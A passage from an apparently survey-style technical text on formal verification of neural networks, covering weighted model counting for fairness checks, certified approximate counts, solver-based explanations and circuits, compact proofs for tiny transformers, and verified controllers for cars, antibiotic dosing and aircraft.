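A plain count treats all inputs as equally likely. Weighted model counting gives each solution a weight and adds up the weights. If the weights are probabilities, the total is the probability that the formula is true.

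Suppose the binarized neuron decides on loans. Let x₁ mean that the applicant has a steady job, x₂ that they belong to a disadvantaged group, and x₃ that they have savings. The neuron approves anyone for whom at least two of "steady job", "not in the group" and "savings" are true. In the population, 30% of people belong to the group. Of those in the group, 60% have a steady job, compared with 80% of everyone else. Half of all people have savings, regardless of group or job.

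This description is a small Bayesian network, a probabilistic model that lists the variables and gives the probability of each one for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Here only the job depends on another variable. The neuron approves four kinds of applicant:

| Job, group, savings | Weight |
|---|---|
| no, no, yes | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07 |
| yes, no, no | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 |
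| yes, no, yes | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 |
| yes, yes, yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09 |

The weights of the inputs on which the neuron fires add up to 0.72, so it approves 72% of applicants, although it fires on only half of its possible inputs. Computing a conditional probability takes two counts. Approved applicants from the group have a total weight of 0.09, so they make up 0.09/0.72 = 12.5% of all approved applicants.

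To pass the model to a solver, a program can add one variable for each probability in the Bayesian network, with clauses that make the variable true exactly when that probability applies. The variable for "0.6" is true when the applicant is in the group and has a steady job, which multiplies the weight by 0.6. In 2005, Sang, Beame and Kautz proposed answering Bayesian network queries by weighted counting. A good counter splits on one variable at a time instead of listing the solutions. Whenever the rest of the formula falls into parts that share no variables, it counts each part separately and multiplies the results.

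### How fairness verifiers use solvers

Demographic parity is a common fairness rule that compares approval rates between groups. It often requires the rate for the disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. In the example, the neuron approves 0.09/0.3 = 30% of the group and 0.63/0.7 = 90% of the others. The ratio is one third, so the neuron breaks the rule.

This differs from the fairness queries of Baluta and colleagues, which change only the sensitive attribute. A network that never receives the attribute passes such a test perfectly, even if its other inputs reveal group membership. Boetius and colleagues consider the test insufficient for that reason. Checking demographic parity can expose the problem, but it requires a model of the population, and a proof based on a wrong model establishes nothing about real applicants.

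FairSquare, a verifier published in 2017 by Albarghouthi and others, bounds the probabilities in the ratio by dividing the input set into boxes. It uses an SMT solver to find more and more boxes in which the decision is constant, and adds up their probabilities until the bounds are tight enough to show whether the ratio is above the limit. Boetius and colleagues replaced the SMT solver, which is the slow part, with bound propagation and reran FairSquare's benchmark, in which the networks have one or two neurons and two or three inputs. On the problems that both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for their tool and 44 seconds for FairSquare. Their tool also solved four problems that FairSquare couldn't finish in 15 minutes.

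Justicia, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021), uses stochastic satisfiability, an extension of SAT in which some variables are random and the solver chooses the values of others. The solver chooses the sensitive attributes that maximize the probability of approval, and then those that minimize it, while the remaining attributes vary at random. For the loan neuron, these probabilities would be 90% and 30%. This is most useful when there are several sensitive attributes, such as gender, race and age, because the solver finds the worst-treated combination without an auditor having to specify it.

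### Certificates for exact counts

A wrong count is as hard to notice as a wrong UNSAT answer. A list of solutions proves a lower bound on the count, but the certificate must also show that no solutions are missing.

For exact counts, Bryant, Nawrocki, Avigad and Heule introduced a format called CPOG in 2023. The counter first rewrites the formula as a graph with two kinds of step. An "or" step joins cases that can't both be true, so their counts add up. An "and" step joins parts that share no variables, so their counts multiply. The neuron, for example, becomes:

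- x₁ is true, and x₂ is false or x₃ is true (3 inputs)
- x₁ is false, x₂ is false and x₃ is true (1 input)

The two cases exclude each other because they disagree on x₁, so the total is 3 + 1 = 4. The certificate proves with clausal steps that the graph and the original formula have the same solutions, and that the cases joined by each "or" exclude each other. The checker can then do the counting itself by simple arithmetic, and can use the same graph for weighted counts. A Bayesian network query could therefore come with a certificate, although the certificate wouldn't cover the probabilities that went into the model. The checker's developers proved a version of it correct in Lean.

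### Certificates for approximate counts

An approximate counter is harder to certify because even a correct run can give a bad estimate. Tan and colleagues proved the algorithm's guarantee once, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and each run then produces a certificate that it followed the algorithm.

For each round, the certificate records how many parity constraints the counter added. It lists at least 73 solutions that remain with one constraint fewer, which shows that the counter didn't add too many, and all the solutions that remain with the full number. The checker tests every listed solution. To prove that the second list is complete, it excludes the solutions on that list and has a solver certify UNSAT. With the usual settings this takes nine UNSAT proofs, one per round, however many queries the counter needed to find the right number of constraints.

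For the neuron with odd parity, the checker would confirm that (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) satisfy both constraints and check a proof that no other input does. This would verify the count of 3 for this round, but not that odd parity was chosen fairly at random.

A developer who could choose the random bits might try many draws and submit one with a conveniently low estimate, and every step of the certificate would still be valid. The random bits therefore stay in the trusted base. In Tan and colleagues' design, a trusted generator supplies the same bits to the counter and the checker. In an audit, the bits should come from the auditor, after the developer has committed to a network.

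The work exposed several faults in ApproxMC, a widely used tool. Its random bits were slightly biased, some starting values sent it into an endless loop, and a published proof had left out the condition that ε is at most 1. The underlying SAT solver also had a bug in its handling of parity constraints that its developers' random tests couldn't catch.

On 1,896 general counting problems, none chosen for neural networks, ApproxMC solved 1,211 without producing certificates and 1,202 when producing them. The checker confirmed 1,018 of the 1,202 (85%). It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46, and took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average.

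### Certified answers for binarized networks

Yang and colleagues applied this pipeline to the 960 robustness queries about binarized networks. The counter finished 663 of them, but the pipeline certified only 41 counts. Translating neurons into clauses was the obstacle, because the certificate has to record a value for every helper variable in every listed solution, and there can be millions of them.

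Yang and colleagues therefore changed the solver, the proof format and the checker so that all three handle a neuron as a single constraint. A proof step can then cite a neuron directly. For example, if a neuron's output x₄ is false, one step derives the clause "¬x₁ or ¬x₃", because x₁ and x₃ together would make the neuron fire. The checker has been proved correct down to its machine code.

They first tested the 125 queries whose answer is UNSAT, with a limit of 500 seconds.

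| Solver and form of the query | Solved | Solved and certified |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| New solver, whole neurons | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved almost all of the queries, but its checker ran out of time on nearly half of the proofs. On the queries that both could certify, the new pipeline was 9 times as fast as CaDiCaL's and 18 times as fast as RoundingSat's.

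For counts, the limit was 5,000 seconds, with the usual tolerance of 0.8 and confidence of 80%.

| Pipeline | Counts finished (of 960) | Counts certified |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, with clauses | 663 | 41 |
| New, with whole neurons | 832 | 827 |

The new pipeline certified 86% of the counts, compared with 4% for the old one, and was 218 times as fast on the counts that both certified. Writing certificates still adds overhead, since the new counter finished 868 queries when it didn't write them, even under a smaller memory limit.

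While building the certification pipeline, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver. Like Jia and Rinard's solver, it keeps a running tally of each neuron's literals. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint to keep the form "at least k". For the example neuron, "at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃" becomes "at least two of ¬x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃". The solver rewrote the literals but not the record of which assignments make them true. Setting x₁ to true could then count towards the constraint instead of against it, so the solver drew false conclusions. They report that ordinary testing was unlikely to find the bug, which they found by running benchmarks through the pipeline.

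Each of the 827 certificates shows that the counter followed the algorithm, but the algorithm is allowed to miss the tolerance up to one time in five. About 165 of the certified counts could therefore be off by more than a factor of 1.8, though the real number is probably much lower. Running more rounds would raise the confidence but require more UNSAT proofs.

Most of the benchmark's queries also do not need the certified counter. The 960 queries match the robustness queries of Baluta and colleagues, and 600 of them concern images within two pixel flips of the original. Running the network on all 5,051 such images gives an exact count, which another auditor can check by repeating the run. The certified counter would be most valuable on the trigger and fairness queries, which have 2⁹⁶ and 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, but Yang and colleagues did not include them in the experiment.

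## Experiments on explaining networks with solvers and proofs

Someone who has to justify a single decision, such as a refused loan, needs to know which facts about the applicant led to it, and a count of how often the network breaks a rule doesn't provide that. Most explanation software estimates which facts mattered from samples. A solver can instead prove that certain input features were enough to determine the output.

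### From an explanation to a query

An abductive explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the network's output, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. The loan neuron from the previous section shows how a solver finds such a set. The neuron approves an applicant if at least two of "steady job", "not in the disadvantaged group" and "savings" are true. In this example, all three are true for the applicant.

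The deletion algorithm goes through the features one at a time and makes one solver query for each. It frees the feature to take any value, and the solver searches for a case in which the decision changes. If there is no such case (UNSAT), the feature stays free, and if there is one (SAT), the algorithm fixes the feature at its actual value.

| Query | Free features | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
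| 1 | job | UNSAT | job stays free |
| 2 | job, group | SAT: no job, in the group, savings | fix "not in the group" |
| 3 | job, savings | SAT: no job, not in the group, no savings | fix "savings" |

The explanation is "not in the group, and has savings". The algorithm could free any one of the three features but no two together, so it has to test each feature along with those it has already freed.

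The result is easy to check. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) points out that an UNSAT answer certifies that the fixed features are sufficient. The counterexamples from queries 2 and 3 show that neither fixed feature can be dropped. A developer could therefore give an auditor one certificate, plus one counterexample for each fixed feature, however many queries the search took.

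The order of the features matters. If the algorithm starts with the group, the explanation becomes "has a job and savings", which is just as correct but doesn't mention the group. For an applicant with a job but no savings, the only explanation is "has a job, and is not in the group". A developer who picks both the applicant and the order could avoid explanations that mention the group, so an auditor should choose both.

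The order can also affect the size of the explanation. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings, and an applicant has all three. If the algorithm frees the guarantor first, it ends with "job and savings". If it leaves the guarantor until last, it ends with "guarantor" alone. Nothing can be dropped from the algorithm's answer, but a smaller explanation may exist.

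*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) finds the smallest explanation with a second algorithm, which learns from counterexamples. Each counterexample changes some of the free features, and any explanation must include at least one of the changed features. The algorithm proposes the smallest set that meets all the requirements so far, and a query checks whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the query returns a new counterexample, which adds a requirement. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

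### Experiments with up to 230,000 neurons

Ignatiev and colleagues explained the decisions of networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, trained on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. With a MIP solver, the deletion algorithm took less than a second per decision on average, but its explanations still kept 60.5% of the features on average. The search for the smallest explanations did not finish within 30 minutes on three of the datasets. On the other nine, it reduced the average share of features kept only from 58% to 53%.

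They then tried images of handwritten digits, with networks that distinguished only two digits. An explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the 784 pixels. No search for a smallest explanation finished within an hour. When the algorithm went through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels from the bottom of the image. This explanation was logically correct but did not show why the network had chosen that digit.

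One reason these explanations are so large is that every free pixel may take any value. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) lets each free pixel change only by a limited amount, as in local robustness. It answers the queries with Marabou and first frees the pixels that least affect the network's confidence. For digits, with changes of up to 5%, an explanation kept 181 pixels and took about three minutes, whereas freeing pixels in a random order kept 294. For traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.5%, explanations kept 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes.

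When Wu and colleagues replaced the complete solver with bound propagation alone, the digit explanations grew to 331 pixels. The algorithm has to keep a pixel whenever bound propagation returns "unknown", even if the pixel doesn't matter, so the explanations are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. However, using bound propagation alone let them explain a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in about two and a half hours per image.

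More recent work uses fewer queries. VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests large batches of pixels and splits a batch only if the test fails. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) avoids most queries by using the linear formula that bound propagation produces. The formula gives an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival label. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the correct label's lead, the method can free the whole group at once.

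In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) instead speed up successive queries. Each query differs from the last by only one or a few pixels, so their program, FaVeX, reuses the cases that branch and bound split the previous query into. On small networks, it was up to 16 times as fast as earlier algorithms.

The table compares results on digit images.

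| Method | ReLUs in the network | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels kept (of 784) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 15 or 20 | any | 501 | 53 s |
| VeriX+ | 20 | 0.05 | 280 | 14 s |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | 20 | 0.05 | 224 | 14 s |
| FaVeX | up to 24,600 | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min |
| FaVeX | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

(Pixels range from 0 to 1. The last row averages only three images.)

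The rows differ in more than the method, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but the running times rise quickly. In the last two rows, the verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations is there because a query timed out after 60 seconds. Some or all of those pixels may be irrelevant.

FAME's gains are also uneven. Combining FAME with VeriX+ produced smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone on three of four small networks and larger ones on the fourth. On a deeper network for color photographs, exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory, while FAME freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The remaining 548 are sufficient, but nobody knows how many of them are necessary.

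*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) acknowledges that verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks and suggests changing the network instead. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the output is the sum of their results. With two labels, the smallest explanation is then simple to find. One computes how far each feature could lower the winning label's lead, then lets features vary, starting with the least harmful, and stops before their combined effect could erase the lead. The paper extends exact explanations to models in which some of the small networks take several features together. The paper's guarantees don't apply to ordinary networks.

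### Checking popular heuristics

Anchors, a widely used explanation tool, divides an image into segments and selects those that are supposedly almost sufficient for the label. It takes 13 seconds for a digit and 26 for a traffic sign, which is much faster than a solver. Wu and colleagues tested 100 of its explanations for each kind of image by keeping the selected segments and replacing the rest of the picture with other images from the same collection.

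| Replacements tried per explanation | Digits: label never changed | Traffic signs: label never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

Someone who tried ten replacements would have judged most of these explanations sound. The Anchors explanations were also larger than VeriX's, at 495 pixels for digits and 558 for traffic signs. LIME, another popular tool, kept 433 and 453 pixels, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether its explanations were sufficient, because LIME isn't designed for that.

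Wu and colleagues list VeriX as 100% robust in the same comparison, which is somewhat misleading. VeriX guarantees only that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 5% or 0.5%, while the test of Anchors replaced pixels completely. VeriX's explanations might have failed that test too. The experiment is good evidence against trusting Anchors' explanations as sufficient conditions, but it doesn't compare the two methods on the same test.

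### Circuits with guarantees

An abductive explanation describes only a network's inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network's internals into parts that people can understand. One of their main goals is to find circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behavior. They usually test a proposed circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values, such as zero or an average, and comparing outputs on sample inputs.

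Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this test into a solver query. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The property to verify is that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a stated set. An ordinary verifier, in this case α,β-CROWN, can then search for an input on which the outputs differ by more than that.

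Their basic algorithm applies the deletion algorithm to neurons or groups of neurons instead of input features. They compared it with a version that checks each deletion only on samples.

| Images | Parts in circuit, sampling | Held for every input in the set | Parts in circuit, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
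| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

(Averages over 100 circuits. Sampling took less than a second.)

The proved circuits hold in every case by construction, because the algorithm deletes a part only after the verifier has proved that the part can be removed. They have only one to three more parts than the sampled circuits, but finding them takes much more computing time. A circuit that failed may still be roughly right, since it fails if the difference exceeds the tolerance on even one input.

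The constants used for the rest of the network are another weak point, since those neurons might never take such values together in practice. Hadad and colleagues also required the circuit to work when the rest of the network takes any values it could produce on a stated set of inputs. Circuits found with zeros or averages met this requirement only 33% to 63% of the time. Circuits proved to meet it were about the same size.

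Deleting parts of a network is trickier than freeing input features, because deleting more parts can repair a broken circuit, whereas freeing more features can never make a failed explanation valid. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines its parts by exclusive or, so two identical parts cancel out. The network should output x₂, and the circuit has three parts, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. Deleting any one of them gives a wrong output, but deleting both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single part. An algorithm that tries only one deletion at a time would stop at three parts and miss this smaller circuit.

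They prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, mainly that the check covers both kinds of variation at once and that the set of inputs for the rest of the network includes the set for the circuit. Under these conditions, the deletion algorithm ends with a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be dropped.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Checking one proposed circuit is as hard as verification in the worst case. An empty circuit has a constant output, so checking it means determining whether the full network's output always stays close to that constant. Finding a good circuit takes many such checks, and their number depends on how small the circuit has to be.

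| Guarantee | Checks needed for n parts | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part can't be dropped | about log n | about 10 |
| No single part can be dropped | up to about n² | up to about a million |
| No smaller circuit exists, trying them all | 2ⁿ | a number with 302 digits |

The first guarantee comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who studied the complexity of circuit discovery. It takes little computation to obtain but is weak, because all but one of the circuit's parts might be unnecessary.

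To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues adapt the method that Ignatiev and colleagues used for features. They search for small groups of parts whose removal always breaks the circuit. Any valid circuit must include at least one part from each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that meets this condition. With groups of up to three parts, this lower limit sometimes matched the size of a circuit already found, which proves in those cases that no smaller one exists.

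### Shorter proofs from understanding

A verifier splits a network into cases without using any information about what the network has learned. Researchers who have that information may be able to prove something about the network's behavior with far fewer cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers are right 99.92% of the time on average.

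People construct these proofs without a solver, by writing a program that calculates a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy and proving by hand that the bound is correct for any transformer of this design. Running the program on a particular set of weights completes the proof. The result resembles a certificate because an auditor can check it by rerunning the calculation, and the number of operations serves as the length of the proof.

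The longest proof runs the transformer on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues shortened it using what they had learned about how the transformer works. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it, so the largest gets most of the weight. The layer then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights.

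Because the layer computes a weighted average, the worst inputs are those with little variety. If the transformer is right on the simpler inputs that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on inputs that mix more numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. An even shorter proof groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

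| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers lumped together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points. The proof in the last row loses precision because it bounds two quantities separately even though both depend on the same number, which is also why intervals failed on the two-neuron network.

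Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the limit tended to be tighter for transformers that followed the described mechanism more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to judge an explanation. If they have misunderstood the mechanism, they must either assume the worst about the parts they got wrong, which lowers the limit, or check those parts case by case, which makes the proof longer.

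The main obstacle is noise in the trained weights, which contain many small irregularities that have no apparent purpose and mostly cancel out. A proof can't rely on this cancellation without justifying it. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof established almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious problem for deeper networks.

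*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task that generalizes addition on a clock face. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The paper argues that earlier explanations of the same networks were incomplete, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter limits than they did. Progress to larger models has been slow because, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have so far had to write each proof by hand.

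A compact proof covers the network's accuracy over all its inputs, which robustness certificates leave out because they cover only its behavior around one image. But the proof allows some errors and doesn't show an auditor which inputs they occur on.

### Whether exact explanations inform anyone

Critics of exact explanations can object that a list of 452 pixels tells a person very little. De Palma and colleagues agree that standard exact explanations are too large to be meaningful on a state-of-the-art network. They therefore separate the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from those for which it timed out. In one of their examples, the pixels with counterexamples are few and trace a recognizable change from one digit to another. On their largest digit network, however, this group contained an average of 207 of the 784 pixels.

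Exact explanations are also local. Each applies to one input, and its contents depend largely on how much that input is allowed to change. For one image of a zero, Wu and colleagues found that no pixel mattered when changes were limited to 1%, so the explanation was empty. With a loose limit, almost every pixel can matter. Wu and colleagues suggest showing how the explanation grows as the limit rises, which avoids choosing a single limit arbitrarily but gives the reader more to interpret.

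Ignatiev and colleagues defend exact methods partly because they can check faster ones. A solver can test whether a heuristic explanation is sufficient and remove any features it doesn't need. This seems a more realistic use than replacing the heuristics, at least for networks small enough to verify, but it doesn't show whether people can understand the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues compare exact explanations only by size, since all of them are correct, but a small set of scattered pixels can be as hard to interpret as a large one.

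The objection is weaker when the features mean something by themselves, as in the loan example, and when the auditor already has a specific concern. An auditor who suspects discrimination can use a single query to determine whether any two applicants who differ only in their group get different decisions, without finding the smallest explanation of each decision. For the loan neuron, the solver would return such a pair.

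## Case studies: whole systems and language models

A robustness proof or an exact explanation covers a single pass through a network. Steering a car takes many passes, and determining whether the car will stay on the road requires connecting a property of the network to a model of the car and its environment.

### One proof in two halves

Some verifiers, including CORA and NNV, can analyze a network together with equations for the machine it controls. They compute which states the machine can reach after each step. Each step adds some approximation error, so their guarantees usually cover only a limited time.

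In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) divide the proof in two instead. They look for a property that makes the whole system safe with any controller that has it. A solver proves that the network has the property, and a theorem prover, such as Imandra, proves that the property is enough for safety. The theorem prover's half doesn't depend on the network's weights, so if the developers retrain the network, only the solver has to run again.

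Their language, Vehicle, keeps the halves consistent. A developer writes the property once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou and definitions for four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). Earlier work by Teuber and others joined the halves with pen and paper, so no program checked that both were about the same property.

Their running example is a car in a crosswind. At each step, a network takes the car's current sensor reading s and its previous reading r, which measure the distance from the center of the road, and changes the car's sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network has to satisfy

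|change + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever s and r both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

The ideal change is r − 2s. With perfect readings it would cancel the car's offset, its drift and the current wind, so the next position would depend only on how much the wind changes. In practice, three things can push the car away from the center:

- the change in the wind, by up to 1
- the sensor errors, by up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75
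- the network's departure from the ideal, by less than 1.25

These add up to less than 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the center. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, which is the range the property covers, so the same argument applies to the next step. The bound holds for any number of steps, although the solver only had to examine a network with two inputs. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in all four theorem provers.

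### Vancomycert: a controller for antibiotic doses

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little of it leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) used Vehicle to prove that a network choosing the doses never causes an overdose in a simple model of the body.

The network's five inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs, and outputs the next dose. The patient gets a dose every 12 hours. The training data came from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed a fixed rule.

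In the model, a dose D raises the concentration while the body absorbs the drug, and the concentration then falls as the body clears it. At time t after the dose, it contributes

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and clearance and V is the volume the drug spreads through. The peak always comes at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), whatever the dose. Its height is therefore the dose times a constant, m. The property for the solver is that, for every concentration c between 0 and the safe limit,

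c + m · dose ≤ limit.

If the limit were 20 and m were 0.5, a patient with a concentration of 14 could get a dose of at most 12. The exponentials now appear only inside m, so the property is linear and Marabou can check it.

In Rocq, Sirman and colleagues proved that any controller with this property keeps the concentration below the limit after any number of doses. The proof goes one dose at a time:

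1. The property guarantees that the first dose is safe.
2. When the next dose is due, every earlier dose has passed its peak, provided that the time between doses is at least the time to the peak. The concentration they leave behind can only fall.
3. The controller adds a dose whose peak fits into the remaining room, so the total stays below the limit until the next dose, and step 2 applies again.

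### Where the dosing proof depends on trust

Rocq checks every step of this argument except Marabou's answer, which Vehicle passes to it as an axiom (a statement accepted without proof). Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver or the translation could invalidate the result. Komendantskaya (2025) argues in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that solvers used in this way need certificates. Marabou can already produce them, and has done so for the ACAS Xu networks, which have more ReLUs than this one. But Vehicle cannot yet pass these certificates to Rocq, and Rocq cannot yet check them. Sirman and colleagues point to SMTCoq, which does this for general SMT solvers, as a model.

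Marabou also can't handle strict inequalities, but proving that a total is at most the limit requires searching for a total strictly above it. The team therefore changed the property. If the concentration is up to 99% of the limit, the total must stay strictly below the limit, and in the last 1% the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount ε. They proved in Rocq that the new version is sufficient if doses below ε count as zero, so a real device would have to round such doses down to zero for the proof to apply.

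The theorem also covers slightly less than its description suggests. Treatment can start with some of the drug already in the patient's blood, but in the published formulas this amount affects only the choice of the first dose. The total that the theorem bounds includes only the controller's doses. The same argument would probably work if the total included the earlier drug as another decreasing term. A certificate from Marabou would not reveal this gap, because the gap is in the theorem's statement.

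Another limitation is that Marabou's answer holds only for the supplied values of the constants kₐ, kₑ and V, while the Rocq theorem holds for any valid values. A patient with different values therefore needs a new query. The simulation that produced the training data adjusts V for age and weight. Doing the same in the property would make it non-linear, so the property uses one value of V for patients from 50 to 100 kg.

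Most importantly, the proof covers only a simplified model and one kind of failure. The model assumes that patients swallow vancomycin, but hospitals usually give it through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A controller that gave almost no vancomycin would also satisfy the property, even though its patients could die of the infection.

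### Networks for aircraft

Aviation regulators expect evidence that safety-critical software has no unintended functions. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, contributed three networks to VNN-COMP that estimate how long an aircraft part will last from a series of sensor readings. The company also wrote a report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2023 on using formal methods for machine learning. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property for these networks:

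- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in a consistent direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 queries, of which 45 held and 17 had a counterexample. The if-then rules resemble ordinary engineering requirements, and an engineer can judge whether they are the right ones. The other two kinds cover only inputs near particular test inputs.

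Another benchmark concerns a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on its path using camera images. Nobody can write down the set of all images the camera might take from a given position, so the benchmark connects the controller to a second network that generates images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The property to verify is that the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model, which researchers can analyze in its place. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, and 59 of the properties held.

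These proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the stated inputs, but they don't cover fog or a wet taxiway if the generator never learned to draw them. Someone has to test the generator against real photographs, and a solver can't help with that.

### What safeNLP verifies about text

The two sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark have a similar weakness. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other concerns medical questions.

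A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. Each query starts from a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" Variants of the sentence are made by changing characters and words and by having another language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. The query's box is the smallest one that contains the vectors of all the variants. The property is that the classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct label.

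The box is a poor substitute for the set of paraphrases. Suppose each sentence were represented by only two numbers, and two variants had the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 2) and (2, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. A box with 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and only a few of its points come from actual variants. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also fall outside the box.

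In 2026 the property failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence a user could type to produce it. For the other 418 boxes, the proof covers all the variants used to build the box, but running the classifier on each variant would have shown the same thing. The proof adds protection only for new paraphrases that fall inside the box.

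The proof also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot can claim to be human even if the classifier recognizes the question perfectly. The benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. A proof about the filter is useful there as long as the rest of the system acts on the filter's output.

### Transformers up to the size of GPT-2

The transformers in VNN-COMP share their basic design with language models but classify small photographs. They have two or three layers and label only about 60% of the photographs correctly. Verifiers try to prove local robustness to changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and α,β-CROWN succeeded for 123 of the 200 images in 2026.

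A few researchers have tested actual language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The paper's method tries to certify that GPT-2's choice stays the same when the vectors that represent the text shift slightly. With a safety multiplier of 1.5, it succeeded on 54% of 50 samples for shifts within a radius of 0.002. Some results in the wider tests were unsound. Raising the multiplier to 2 eliminated them but lowered the success rate to 40%. Finding no unsound results in 450 tests is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method is sound.

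*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, a sound but incomplete verifier, on several language models including GPT-2. The input sets come from replacing words earlier in the text, which is closer to what a user could do than shifting vectors. CORA goes through a network layer by layer and encloses the possible outputs of each in a zonotope, a shape described by a center and a list of directions. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team, which works towards verifying large GPT models using a similar representation of sets.

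| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifier | about 4,000 | a box around one sentence's variants | the sentence keeps its label |
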